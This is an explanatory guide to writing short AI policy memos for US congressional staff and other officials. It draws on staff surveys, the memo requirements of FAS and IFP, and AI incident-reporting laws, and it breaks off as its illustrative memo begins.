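# Writing short policy memos for AI policymakers and their staff

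## Who reads policy memos and why they are short

A policy memo is a short document that recommends a particular action to a particular decision-maker. Researchers, think tanks, companies and campaigners send memos to legislators and officials, and more often to their staff. People in AI policy usually tell researchers whose results bear on government that nobody there has time to read the paper, and that a page or two with one specific request (the "ask") will do more good. Several organisations that publish AI policy proposals set word or page limits.

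Memos often draw on two longer kinds of document, policy briefs and white papers. A policy brief summarises evidence and options for a wider policy audience, and may recommend one of the options. A white paper sets out the full research and reasoning behind a policy position. People use these names loosely, and many documents with "brief" in the title are really memos.

Suppose, for example, that a research group tests ten AI models that the US military might buy, and finds that six of them reveal confidential instructions to anyone who phrases the request cleverly. The group's forty-page white paper covers how the team chose the models, what they typed, how often each model failed, and which earlier results disagree, and it includes a chapter on what governments could do. The four-page policy brief gives the result in a paragraph and a chart, then the cost and drawbacks of three options: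 leaving testing to the developers, requiring independent tests before purchase, or paying a government laboratory to run them.

The memo goes to one person, the aide who handles defense for a senator on the Armed Services Committee. It might begin: "The Senator should ask the committee to require independent security tests before the Defense Department buys an AI model. Six of the ten models we tested leaked confidential instructions." The second sentence condenses the white paper's forty pages of research to support the request. The rest of the memo is a paragraph of reasons, a line on cost, a phone number and a link to the white paper.

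### Inside a congressional office

A member of the US House of Representatives has more than 700,000 constituents. Meeting each of them for 15 minutes, 40 hours a week, would take over 80 years, according to Suhay, Cloyd and colleagues in *Recommended Practices for Science Communication with Policymakers*, a guide from American University and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). So staff do most of the daily work, and a staffer is nearly always the first to read a memo.

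Kirshenbaum (2025), a fisheries biologist who became a Senate aide, describes the staff ranks in *“R&D” Means Something Different on Capitol Hill*. The chief of staff runs the office and is among the member's closest advisers. The legislative director oversees all policy. Under the director, each legislative assistant handles a wide range of issues. As the office's "science person", Kirshenbaum had to cover everything from clean energy to the clean-up of polluted land. The staffer responsible for technology and telecoms commonly takes on AI too, along with social media, data privacy and satellite launches.

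Each committee has its own staff, who work under its members. In the House, committee staff tend to be specialists with technical backgrounds and deep knowledge of a few topics, while aides in members' personal offices tend to be generalists with social science degrees. Suhay and colleagues offer this as a rule of thumb with exceptions. A committee specialist may therefore learn nothing new from a memo written for a generalist.

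A memo generally goes first to the staffer who handles the issue. The writer finds out who that is from the office's website or by calling the front desk, then emails that person. *Effectively Communicating with DC Policymakers*, a guide for people worried about AI risk, recommends sending the memo with the meeting request and attaching supporting documents as appendices. If the staffer agrees to meet, the conversation is short. Afterwards the staffer drops the idea, takes it to the legislative director or includes it in advice to the member. In American University's *Social Aspects of Communication*, a web chapter of the same AAAS guide, staffers describe recommending floor votes, drafting bills and planning hearings.

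The member may therefore only ever see a staffer's version of the outsider's page. Besides saving reading time, brevity makes it easier for a busy staffer who is not an expert to retell the argument accurately.

Keeping a memo short does not make staff trust its author, though. Kirshenbaum interviewed 30 chiefs of staff, legislative directors and legislative assistants, and nearly all ranked party leaders, committee staff and lobbyists above universities, think tanks and nonprofits as sources. None would call a scientist first with a scientific question. Newer staff said they relied on web searches and on government sources such as the Congressional Research Service, which writes reports for Congress. Suhay and colleagues, however, heard that most policymakers hold universities, scientific societies and government laboratories in high regard. An aide can respect a university and still call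 a lobbyist whose number they already have.

### Agency officials and British civil servants

An official in a federal agency wants to know whether the agency already has the power to do what the memo requests. Agencies often have wide discretion over how to carry out the laws Congress writes. They must also take public comments on proposed rules, which gives outsiders a formal way to contribute that has no close equivalent in a congressional office. A comment can be long and technical because the people drafting the rule need the detail, so it may be a better place for an AI researcher's forty-page paper than any meeting.

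In Britain the main reader is a civil servant who advises a minister, usually in a "submission", a short paper that sets out the issue, the options and a recommendation. An outsider's memo is useful to that official if part of it can go straight into the submission. McAlary, Grama and Sigdel (2026) interviewed more than 30 current and former senior officials, academics and people who connect the two for *Government and academia*, a report for the Institute for Government, a London think tank. They describe policymaking at speed as the norm across Whitehall, and cite earlier work by the institute in which officials said they often had little choice but to sideline evidence. They also found a lingering belief among officials that academic research is too theoretical and has too few practical recommendations, which they consider partly fair.

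That complaint resembles the American demand for an ask, but McAlary and colleagues propose a different remedy. They focus more on making researchers easy to reach than on the length of documents, and they suggest standing networks and advisory groups that an official can call on when a minister wants an answer quickly.

### Vehicles, report language and windows

Most bills introduced in Congress never become law, so an ask that depends on a new bill passing by itself is unlikely to succeed. Experienced writers look for a legislative vehicle, which is a bill likely to pass anyway that a legislator can attach the proposal to. The annual defense bill is the usual example. The invented memo above relies on it, since a senator on the Armed Services Committee can propose one extra clause while the committee is working on the text.

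If getting a clause into a bill is unrealistic, it may still be possible to get report language. When a committee sends a bill to the full chamber, it normally publishes a report explaining the bill, which can include instructions to agencies. In the example, the committee might tell the Defense Department to explain by March how it tests the AI models it buys. Such instructions are usually not legally binding, but agencies have good reason to heed the committees that oversee them. Suhay and colleagues list report language among sixteen things an elected official can do, along with writing to the head of an agency, questioning a witness and requesting wording in a spending bill.

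A policy window is a limited period in which a decision is open to influence. Some windows follow the calendar, such as the yearly spending process, which typically begins in February. Suhay and colleagues advise getting information to an office while staff are still drafting a bill, because outsiders have much less effect once a committee has finished with it. Other windows open without warning, after an accident or a scandal. In either case the writer may have only days, which favours a document they can finish, check and send in that time.

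### The evidence on readers' time

Much of what outsiders know about congressional readers comes from the research behind the AAAS guide. Suhay and colleagues confidentially interviewed 22 members of Congress and 20 staff from both parties, and surveyed a random sample of more than 600 scientists who belong to the AAAS. Suhay presented the results in January 2019, according to American University's *Improving Science Communication with Policymakers*, so the interviews predate the current interest in AI.

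Members and staff interviewed for American University's web chapter *Planning Ahead* "frequently mentioned" the importance of succinct memos and presentations. One staffer said that scientists expect an hour or two to explain a topic, but meetings on Capitol Hill rarely last longer than 30 minutes. Staff also get a lot of email every day, and they often ignore anything that looks automated or begins "Dear Representative". According to American University's *Communication Goals*, interviewees also stressed that visitors should arrive with a specific request.

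The guide recommends bringing a one-page document to a first meeting and having technical details ready in case the reader is an expert. It adds that staff look over a document for signs that they can trust it, such as a longer research report that supports the one-pager.

These interviews are good evidence of what readers say they want but weaker evidence of what works, because people are not always right about what persuades them. The guide also doesn't report how many of the 42 interviewees raised length. The study didn't compare the same argument at different lengths, and it would take a trial to determine whether "succinct" should mean one page or three.

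Surveys of staff help explain the hurry. In the second half of 2017 the Legislative Branch Capacity Working Group, a group of political scientists and think-tank researchers, sent questionnaires to all 8,485 professional staff in Washington who worked for a member of Congress, a committee or a party leader. They received 441 replies, about 5 percent. Staff chose whether to reply, so this was not a random sample. The group gives a margin of error of 4.5 percentage points, which is about right for a random sample of that size but does not account for bias in who replied. That bias could run in either direction, because the busiest staff may have had no time for a survey, or the most fed up may have been keenest to reply.

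In *Congressional Brain Drain*, Furnas and LaPira combined the 2017 answers with a second round in 2019, for a total of nearly 800 staff. That implies roughly 350 replies in 2019, but their summary of findings gives no response rate for that round. More than 65 percent of staff worked at least 50 hours a week. The average legislative staffer dealt with two to six issue areas every day. Average tenure was 3.1 years, and most of those who managed a policy portfolio had only a year or two of experience in Congress.

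Staff seem to need short memos because they lack time, not because they cannot follow long ones. LegBranch's *Staff have the skills to assist Congress, but they need more resources* (2018) bases the conclusion in its title on a survey sent to over 12,000 staff, of whom 525, a little over 4 percent, responded. The Congressional Management Foundation, whose survey of 184 senior staffers is cited in Brookings' *Congress has a capacity problem*, also attributed the trouble to a lack of capacity. None of these samples is strong, but the findings agree with one another and with the interviews that time is short. A writer can fairly assume a capable reader who is new to the subject and in a hurry. None of the surveys covered how many pages such a reader will tolerate.

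People who have lobbied Congress on AI report similar experiences, though their evidence is anecdotal. Akash Wasil held some 50 to 70 meetings about AI risk with congressional staffers in May and June 2023, and says many of them wanted to know whether there was draft legislation. Wasil began bringing a printed one-page summary about halfway through the meetings and concluded that it would have been better to bring one from the start. Wasil thought the main effect of the meetings was that staff gave AI more thought and made it a higher priority, but there are no accounts from the staffers to check this against.

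In 2025, Jason Green-Lowe estimated that a policy staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year for each AI proposal. Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for strict AI safety laws until its funding ran out, and he was arguing at the time for more money for lobbying. He assumed that a staffer works 3,000 hours a year, split evenly across six policy categories with 20 topics in each, which leaves 25 hours for AI. Splitting those hours among 25 competing proposals gives each one an hour, which he reduced to 20 to 30 minutes to account for interruptions. The estimate is sometimes misquoted as 20 to 30 minutes a year for AI as a whole. Its inputs are round guesses, and staff presumably ignore most proposals and spend days on a few, so it is best taken as an illustration of how crowded a staffer's portfolio is.

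### Attention to AI in late 2026

The 25-hour figure is probably out of date. In September 2026, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI development. The same month, some House Democrats called on the Speaker to delay a recess until the House had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026). Action lagged well behind, though. News From The States judged in *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) that the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a fairly toothless one on electricity costs.

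Popular subjects attract more memos, so growing attention to AI does not give staff more time for each one. Congress also has few technologists of its own to sort them. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, wants it to rebuild the in-house technology office it lost in 1995. Staff also spend time on ordinary mail. Neblo (2025) testified to a House committee that about one in seven adults contact their member in a year, and that even this regularly overwhelms staff. Marci Harris, whose nonprofit trains congressional offices to use AI, told Quartz (2026) that AI is making the overload worse because lobbyists and constituents now write with it too.

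The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that both chambers have cleared chatbots for official work, and that aides use them to sort mail, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments. Other aides told the Washington Examiner that they use such tools to summarise reports and put dense text into plain language. This weakens one argument for the short memo, since an aide can now reduce a white paper to a paragraph in seconds. But the software then determines what the paragraph includes, and it may leave out the writer's request.

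## What four organisations ask for

Two American organisations, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and the Institute for Progress (IFP), publish instructions on how long an AI policy memo should be and what it should contain. Both invite proposals from outsiders, coach the authors through several drafts and publish the results. Two organisations based in Britain, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), do not appear to have published any instructions.

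### The Federation of American Scientists

Scientists from the wartime atomic bomb project founded FAS in 1945. It is now a nonprofit in Washington that works on science and technology policy, and its Day One Project publishes memos by outside authors. The project began in 2019 as an attempt to collect 100 proposals that the next presidential administration could start on immediately.

The project's current instructions, the Federation of American Scientists' *Turning big ideas into real-world impact*, define a Day One memo as a concise proposal with clear recommendations that policymakers can adopt. Drawing attention to a problem is not enough. Authors have to supply five things:

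- a short summary of the idea, with any supporting research
- the problem it addresses
- why the problem is urgent and why now is the time to act
- who would make the decision, and the steps that person would take
- what becomes possible if the idea works

The invented memo about leaky AI models would do well on the fourth item because it names a senator and something the senator can do in committee. It would fail on the third because it doesn't explain why the committee should act this year.

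FAS accepts ideas all year through an Open Call and reviews them monthly. Accepted authors then spend a few hours a week, over 4 to 12 weeks, exchanging drafts with FAS staff and, in some cases, attending required training. FAS publishes only memos that have come through one of its programmes, so authors can't send in a finished one. The Open Call currently favours ideas about how the government funds and manages research, so someone writing about AI may have a better chance with an AI programme, of which FAS has recently run two.

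One is a six-month, part-time fellowship in AI safety policy. *Policy Ideas for a Safer AI Future* (Stephenson, Langevin and Gerhardt, 2025) introduced the six memos from the January to June 2025 round, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) ran with the Aspen Institute. Fellows received mentoring, introductions to people in government and help with their drafts. Places are scarce, and more than 3,700 people applied for the autumn 2026 round, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026).

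The other programme was a "policy sprint" on fairness and trust in AI, in partnership with the Kapor Foundation. The Federation of American Scientists' call for proposals, *Policy Sprint*, closed in November 2025 and offered $2,000 for each completed memo. It is the most detailed public statement of what FAS wants from an AI memo. Applicants had to identify a specific harm, document it and explain why it was a priority. They had to name their main audience, such as a federal agency or a city's chief technology officer, and explain why that was the right level of government to act. They also had to list the laws and programmes that already applied, and so check whether the official needed any new power.

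Applicants also had to disclose any use of general-purpose AI models in drafting and show that they had used them carefully. An invented citation gives officials little reason to trust the rest of a memo, so the rule protects FAS as well as the reader. Applicants described their policy experience in up to 300 words, but those who had never tried to change government policy could explain how they understood it to be done.

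Some of these criteria make memos longer. FAS wanted each proposal to target a defined government audience, but also to give enough context for policymakers, technical experts and affected communities. It also asked how other jurisdictions could adapt the idea. A senator's aide needs little of that, and each addition takes at least a paragraph. The call set no maximum length.

### How long FAS memos are

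An earlier version of the Day One instructions, in the Federation of American Scientists' (FAS) *Democratizing the policymaking process*, did limit memos to "2-3 pages and under 1000 words". The same page listed FAS's latest memos, from January 2025, with reading times of 6, 10, 12 and 12 minutes. Most people can read 1,000 words in less than 12 minutes, so the two longest memos probably exceeded the limit.

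A hand count of four AI memos confirms the gap. Two come from that January 2025 list: the Federation of American Scientists' *An Agenda for Ensuring Child Safety in the AI Era* and *Fighting Fakes and Liars' Dividends* (Cooke, 2025), which proposes research into telling real media from fake. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) is a fellowship memo on security research. *The Federal Government Should Pilot a Decision Subject Representative Program* (Lenhart, 2026), from the sprint, proposes that people affected by automated decisions advise the agencies that buy and set standards for such systems.

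| Memo | Date | Approximate words | Reading time given by FAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAS child safety agenda | January 2025 | 2,200 | 10 minutes |
| Cooke | January 2025 | 3,200, with captions and a table | 12 minutes |
| Kraprayoon | June 2025 | 1,850, plus 550 of questions and answers | 7 minutes |
| Lenhart | June 2026 | 2,600, plus 330 of questions and answers | 10 minutes |

One of the two January memos was more than double the limit, and the other was more than triple. Kraprayoon's and Lenhart's memos had the shortest reading times in their batches, so the others are probably longer. The ten sprint memos in the Federation of American Scientists' *Source Code* (2026) have reading times of 10 to 20 minutes, with an average of 15. At 220 to 270 words a minute, the pace the four counts imply, the average sprint memo has 3,300 to 4,000 words. A 20-minute memo would take all the time that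 Green-Lowe guessed a staffer has for one AI proposal in a year.

FAS has since dropped the limit from its instructions and now says only that a memo is concise. It has not published a reason, but it may have found that writers were not keeping to the limit.

All four long memos open with a summary that is close to a short memo in itself, followed by a section headed "Challenge and Opportunity" and a "Plan of Action" with numbered recommendations. Kraprayoon's summary states the problem and three proposals in about 150 words, and a staffer could stop there. Some summaries reach the request sooner than others. The child safety agenda begins with what the next administration should do, whereas Cooke spends five sentences on the dangers of synthetic media before asking for anything.

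Useful material can also end up at the bottom. Kraprayoon proposes a fellowship costing about $40 million a year, but explains only in the questions at the end that agencies could start with a $5–10 million pilot under their existing powers. An official with no new money would want to know about the pilot first.

The memos also differ in how many decision-makers they address. The child safety agenda assigns work to eight federal agencies as well as Congress, so it is closer to a programme for a whole administration than to a typical memo. Lenhart addressed three decision-makers, with a separate recommendation for each and draft legislative text for Congress. Cooke addressed three recommendations to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards, and a fourth to the 118th Congress, which had ended two weeks before the memo came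 out. Staff would have known what Cooke meant. Such slips can happen when drafting takes months, but a final check of names and dates would have caught this one.

A more recent FAS memo, published in 2026, is tighter. It makes two recommendations for changing how the government carries out Executive Order 14409, which set up classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The Defense Department should have federally funded research centres run the tests, and NIST should publish the criteria for companies that get early access to the models. The memo estimates that the testing would cost $30–75 million in the first year and offers a one-year pilot as a fallback. The background, precedents and objections still take up several pages.

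The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) presented the sprint memos in person at a two-hour briefing in a Senate office building, followed by a reception. Its *Source Code* event listing records 99 attendees but does not show how many were staffers. FAS also published *SOURCE CODE: A Policy Agenda for Fostering Trust and Fairness in AI*, a long essay that explains why fairness is hard to define and why earlier rules failed in practice. The individual memos are long even though the essay covers the general argument.

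It is harder to establish whether the memos change policy. On the earlier Day One page, FAS credited its community of more than 300 contributors with having "inspired" over $2.6 billion in federal investment, eight federal initiatives and four executive actions. FAS did not break these figures down by memo on that page, or explain how it separated a memo's influence from the other factors behind a spending decision. On the current page, FAS claims more broadly that many of the ideas have become policy.

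### The Institute for Progress

The Institute for Progress (IFP) is a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy, including AI, biotechnology, infrastructure and high-skilled immigration. Its *Team* page describes its aim as "counterfactual policy impact", meaning policy changes that would not have happened without its work. IFP tries not to measure success by the number of papers it publishes. Its staff advise federal agencies and brief people on Capitol Hill. Foundations pay for most of this with money not tied to particular projects, so staff can drop what they are doing when a chance to influence policy arises.

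The Institute for Progress' best-known AI publication is *The Launch Sequence* (2025), a collection of proposals for things the United States should build to prepare for advanced AI. The original 16 proposals include a programme to rewrite insecure open-source software and one to check scientific results automatically. Most have a subtitle beginning "How to", so a reader can see from the list what the author wants done.

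In January 2026 the Institute for Progress invited outsiders to propose more. An author starts with a pitch of 200 to 400 words. If IFP likes the pitch, it asks for an outline, and if the outline is promising, its staff help the author turn it into a project plan of under 2,000 words. IFP expects to publish the plan 8 to 14 weeks after accepting the pitch, with outside experts commenting during that time. It pays $10,000 for a published plan, five times what FAS offered in the sprint. Someone with an idea but no time to develop it can submit just the pitch, and receives $1,000 if IFP publishes a plan based on it.

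A good pitch explains how much the problem matters, such as in lives or dollars, and sets out a specific solution and how to build it. It also has to show why companies will not solve the problem quickly enough on their own. For the leaky models, the author would need to explain why developers who already want military contracts would not fix the leaks themselves. FAS does not list this among its five requirements, but its authors still face the question. Kraprayoon answers it at the end of the memo, arguing that companies fix the failures their customers notice and neglect basic research that brings in no revenue.

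IFP's call has no rule about disclosing the use of AI in drafting, although it lists a coming glut of mediocre AI-written grant proposals among the problems IFP wants solved.

The call is also less of a model for policy memos than it looks, because its intended readers have changed. IFP wrote the original collection mainly for the US government. It now also wants projects that can go ahead on philanthropic money alone, and its advisers include the head of a philanthropic organisation and a co-founder of OpenAI. A plan for a foundation has to show that a team can deliver the project. A legislative aide is more likely to ask which committee has jurisdiction and who will object, and IFP does not ask authors to address either question.

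IFP reports several results from the first collection. It says the proposal for "X-Labs", large research teams funded as institutions, inspired a new billion-dollar programme at the National Science Foundation and a bipartisan bill. Following another proposal, a philanthropic fund had just formed to buy companies' drug-approval documents. A bill based on the proposal for automated checking of science was being drafted in January 2026. The software proposal's author won grants, partly funded by IFP itself, to explore founding a nonprofit.

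These are more specific than the FAS totals, and a sceptic could check each one, but they are weaker as evidence for the format. Caleb Watney, who wrote the X-Labs proposal, is one of IFP's founders and has contacts that an outside researcher lacks. IFP also counts authors who "are continuing to build their solutions", some of whom might have done so anyway. It promoted the collection hard, too, by submitting the proposals to a congressional initiative on faster science and preparing bound copies for all 535 congressional offices. Senator Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, did thank IFP for coordinating proposals to help guide that initiative, but in an endorsement that IFP printed with the collection.

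Watney also appeared on ChinaTalk, a podcast about technology and policy, to discuss how think tanks should work. The other guest was Max Bodach of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that works mainly with the political right. The podcast's summary includes the view that whoever wrote a brief should also sell it on Capitol Hill, though the summary's wording may be blunter than what either guest said. This makes practical sense, because an author can answer a staffer's technical question on the spot and will hear which part of the proposal caused trouble. It suits a think tank with an office in Washington better than a researcher who has to fly in and may never have met a congressional aide.

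### GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience

GovAI is a research organisation that began at the University of Oxford. It studies how governments and companies should manage advanced AI and trains researchers through fellowships. CLTR is a London think tank that advises the British government on extreme risks, including those from AI and biotechnology.

Neither GovAI nor CLTR has a public guide, so there is no stated word limit or list of required parts to compare with those in the American guides. Editors and fellowship supervisors may still pass on unpublished advice, but neither organisation is a source for a one-page or two-page rule. An author hoping to work with either is better off asking for a recent example written for the same reader.

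The American instructions would need changes for Britain. Most of what FAS asks for would help a civil servant drafting a submission to a minister, particularly the questions about existing powers and the steps to take. But much American advice is written for a legislator's office that can introduce a bill or an amendment independently of the government, whereas British ministers and their departments control most of what becomes law.

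### How the requirements compare

| Organisation | Length | Addressee | Required parts | Review process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAS Day One Project | "Concise"; formerly 2–3 pages and under 1,000 words | A decision-maker chosen by the author | Summary and evidence, problem, urgency, decision-maker and steps, expected result | Monthly selection, then 4–12 weeks of coaching |
| FAS AI sprint | No limit in the call | A defined audience at any level of US government | Documented harm, existing legal tools, recommendations, feasibility, disclosure of AI use | Written application, then editorial guidance |
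| IFP Launch Sequence | Pitch of 200–400 words; plan under 2,000 words | Philanthropic funders or policymakers | Problem and its scale, why markets will not solve it, concrete solution | Pitch, outline and plan, with expert comments, over 8–14 weeks |
| GovAI | No public guide found | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| CLTR | No public guide found | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

FAS and IFP agree more about content than length. Both want a specific problem, a reason it can't wait or won't solve itself, and a solution concrete enough for someone to start on. Both also test the idea in a short pitch first, so that nobody spends weeks drafting a proposal that no one could take up. Daniel Correa, the chief executive of FAS, sits on IFP's board and endorsed *The Launch Sequence*, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two organisations were unconnected.

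FAS and IFP both publish memos longer than one or two pages. At about 500 words to a page, IFP allows nearly four pages, and the four FAS memos run from roughly four to six and a half. One or two pages is the right length for the pitch an author sends to the think tank and for the summary at the top of a finished memo. A writer who has published with FAS or IFP and then gets a meeting with a staffer will probably still need to write a separate page for the staffer.

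## Turning a research finding into a request

Many research papers end with a recommendation too vague for anyone to carry out. For example, US state laws require an AI company to report the same serious incident to different state bodies on different deadlines. Suppose a researcher compares these laws and concludes that "policymakers should harmonise AI incident reporting." A staffer may agree and still have nothing to take to the legislative director, because the recommendation doesn't specify who should act or what they should do.

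Published memos can be almost as vague. The Federation of American Scientists' *Day One 2025* (2024) lists memos with a one-line summary of each. Of the 15 summaries from a single week in June 2024, nearly all for memos about AI, only eight name who should act. One of the eight asks Congress to create a voluntary hub for AI incident reports. The summary of a memo on health equity calls policy action "essential" but doesn't name who should take it.

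### Checking the current law

The researcher first has to make sure the finding still holds. The rules on AI incidents changed several times in 2026, and a staffer who spots an outdated deadline will doubt the rest of the memo.

California gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", according to the text of the law on CounselStack, a legal research site. New York will give them 72 hours, and their reports will go to a new office in the state's financial regulator (*New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

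No federal law requires these reports yet, but two bills in the U.S. House would. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) deals only with reporting, while the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is much broader.

| Law or bill | Who receives the report | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | In force |
| New York | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 |
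| AI Incident Reporting Act | Secretary of Commerce | 7 days | Introduced in June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | 72 hours | Sent to committee in July 2026 |

The federal deadline has already changed once. An earlier draft from the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act allowed 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on their own draft, which would override state AI laws.

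The problem looks smaller than the paper implied when the two state laws are read side by side. Both require companies to report the same four things: the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved a model in internal use. Both also require a warning to the authorities within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. A company could write one report and send it to both states within 72 hours. The researcher can still say that the rules differ, but would have trouble calling them a heavy burden.

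The laws also let regulators in both states accept an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of their own reporting rules. A company that declares it will follow the federal document then complies with state law by following it, and breaks state law if it doesn't. A federal agency could therefore end the mismatch by publishing a document that both states accept.

### Choosing a decision and someone to make it

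To act on the finding, California's legislature could shorten its deadline, Congress could replace both state laws, or a federal agency could write the guidance document. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Policy Entrepreneurship*, a guide for donors and technical experts, recommends asking who would have to approve each option and who would carry it out. The guidance document does well on both counts because only one agency would have to write it and two state offices would have to accept it. NIST is the obvious author because it already produces voluntary standards for AI.

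Jason Green-Lowe, whose estimate of staffers' time appears above, thinks most AI governance research never gets this specific. In a 2025 essay he listed eleven "orphaned" policies, which researchers have proposed but nobody has worked out in detail and taken to a decision-maker. One is a government promise not to prosecute AI companies under competition law for meeting to agree on safety standards. Researchers suggested it in 2021, but he knew of nobody who had drafted the letter for the Justice Department official to sign.

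He advises naming agencies and numbers. For example, "The government could require owners of advanced AI chips to register their location" becomes a proposal that the Department of Energy hire three full-time staff to collect and analyse annual reports on two named types of chip. The second version takes more research and is easier to attack, but it gives critics specific details to question, such as whether three people are enough.

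Green-Lowe also recommends drafting the text of the bill, letter or contract clause. He thinks this is less daunting than it sounds, because a useful bill may be only three pages long, cheap textbooks teach the style, and Congress has its own Office of Legislative Counsel to correct the drafting. His organisation, the Center for AI Policy, did not always manage it. One of its founders strongly favoured compulsory insurance for AI developers, but the group never decided how much cover to require.

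### Finding the legal authority

After the Center for AI Policy wrote model legislation, readers kept asking which department would run the new office it proposed. The center's staff studied the structure of the Departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security and talked to people at NIST. They learned that NIST does not regulate companies and had no interest in hosting enforcement. Green-Lowe doubts that they would have learned this from a literature review, since academic papers rarely discuss what NIST wants.

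The group concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new regulatory office. Senator Mitt Romney proposed the same arrangement in December 2024, and the FRONTIER Act would also put a new official in charge at Commerce. Green-Lowe is describing his own organisation's work, and the model bill never became law. But the mistake was real, and the group would probably have missed it if they had stopped at "the government should regulate advanced AI".

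NIST writes voluntary standards, so it was the wrong agency for enforcement, but it suits the incident-reporting proposal. It would write a voluntary reporting standard, and the states would punish companies that broke it. Congress gave NIST the power to develop AI standards in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, so a new president can't remove that power by executive order.

### Choosing the route

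A new bill is the most obvious route and often the slowest. Two bills on incident reporting already exist, so a third would compete with them. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, thought separating reporting from broader AI legislation could help it win bipartisan support, according to PYMNTS. The FRONTIER Act instead combines reporting with audits and emergency powers. It would also stop states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties on developers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass a bill before 3 January 2027, that bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to start again.

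In December, the next round of spending bills is a better prospect than an amendment to the annual defense bill, because Congress is normally settling the defense bill's final text by then. A senator can ask the Appropriations Committee to put a paragraph in its report directing NIST to write the standard. Report language usually isn't binding, but that matters less when the agency already has the power to do the work and needs only a reason to prioritize it. Dedicated funding would be necessary only if NIST couldn't afford the work.

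NIST could also act without hearing from Congress. Renaissance Philanthropy argues that outsiders underrate this kind of executive action, and credits one new immigration rule with a 30 percent rise in the use of a visa for people with exceptional abilities. It also describes how campaigners for organ donation reform began to emphasise kidneys because dialysis takes up one percent of the federal budget. Within a year or two, the White House had included their reform in an executive order on kidney health.

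### What a charity may ask for

The route also affects who can pay for the work. Charities organized under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code do much of the research on AI policy. The code bars them from backing candidates and from making lobbying a "substantial" part of their activities. Because "substantial" is vague, a charity can choose a fixed limit on its lobbying spending instead. The limit is 20 percent of the first $500,000 it spends on its mission each year, plus lower percentages of any spending above that, up to a total of $1 million.

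Under the fixed limit, a charity is lobbying when it gives a legislator or staffer its view on specific legislation, even if nobody has introduced the bill yet. Asking an agency to issue a standard doesn't count. Treasury regulations exempt "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research", which may take a side if it includes a "sufficiently full and fair exposition of the pertinent facts" for readers to form their own opinion. The charity can't send such work only to people who already share its view. A separate exemption covers technical advice that a committee has requested in writing.

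Green-Lowe cites the research exemption to argue that charities can safely state firm conclusions, and he is right that the law doesn't require them to end every paper with "more research is needed". But a forty-page white paper can qualify for the exemption much more easily than a one-page memo that gives the other side two sentences. A charity that asks a senator for a paragraph in a spending bill's report would be prudent to count the time towards its lobbying limit.

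### Estimating cost and staff

Green-Lowe's example of a proposal with enough detail is the Federation of American Scientists' memo *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats*. It grew out of a longer report, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, June 2024), which proposed a process for sharing early information about AI abilities that could serve both attackers and defenders. Three of the report's six authors wrote the memo, which opens its recommendations with what Congress should do.

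The memo asked Congress to give the job to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. It explained the choice and described three other possible homes. It also followed an imaginary report step by step, from a company that discovers its model can break into computer systems to the cybersecurity agency that uses the model to find and fix weaknesses. It estimated that the office would need $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 each. Green-Lowe praised the budget, the staffing estimate, the choice of a specific home for the office and the explanation of who would do what. He thought a legislator could hand the document to the Office of Legislative Counsel and get a bill back.

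Part of the memo's case for the bureau was that it already received reports from AI companies under Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI. That argument went out of date within months, when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The memo had warned that the next administration might overturn the reporting requirements and had listed alternatives to the bureau, which made the proposal easier to repair.

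Writing a reporting standard costs much less than running an office to receive reports. This illustration assumes four NIST staff for a year at $250,000 each including overheads, or $1 million in total. The writer of a real memo would check that guess with someone who has managed similar work at NIST. The cost of an office is harder to estimate because nobody has published a count of the reports it would handle. California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

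### Writing the page

The 2025 guide for people worried about AI risk recommends a memo of one to three pages in five parts. The memo opens with the "bottom line up front" (BLUF), one sentence that gives the request and the main reason for it. Next come a summary of three to five sentences, the background, the significance for this particular reader, and the recommendation. The guide advises making a single proposal if possible, presenting the counterarguments, and explaining why the benefits outweigh them. It also suggests asking someone with government experience to read the draft.

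The guide's example of a first sentence is that the Department of Energy should build a plant in Texas to process critical minerals, which would reduce dependence on China and create 2,500 jobs in East Texas. An aide to a Texas senator would see the point at once, but an aide to an Ohio senator would need a different reason to support the plant.

The MIT Communication Lab, which coaches scientists and engineers in writing, sets a stricter limit of one page. It warns that busy readers skim headings and the first sentences of paragraphs, so a heading should state the point. "23% of West Virginians Rely on Medicare for Health Insurance" is more useful to a skimmer than "Importance of Medicare in West Virginia". One page has little room for both a BLUF and a summary that repeats it, so the summary should be cut.

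Here is the illustrative memo:

> To: Technology aide to a senator on the Appropriations Committee
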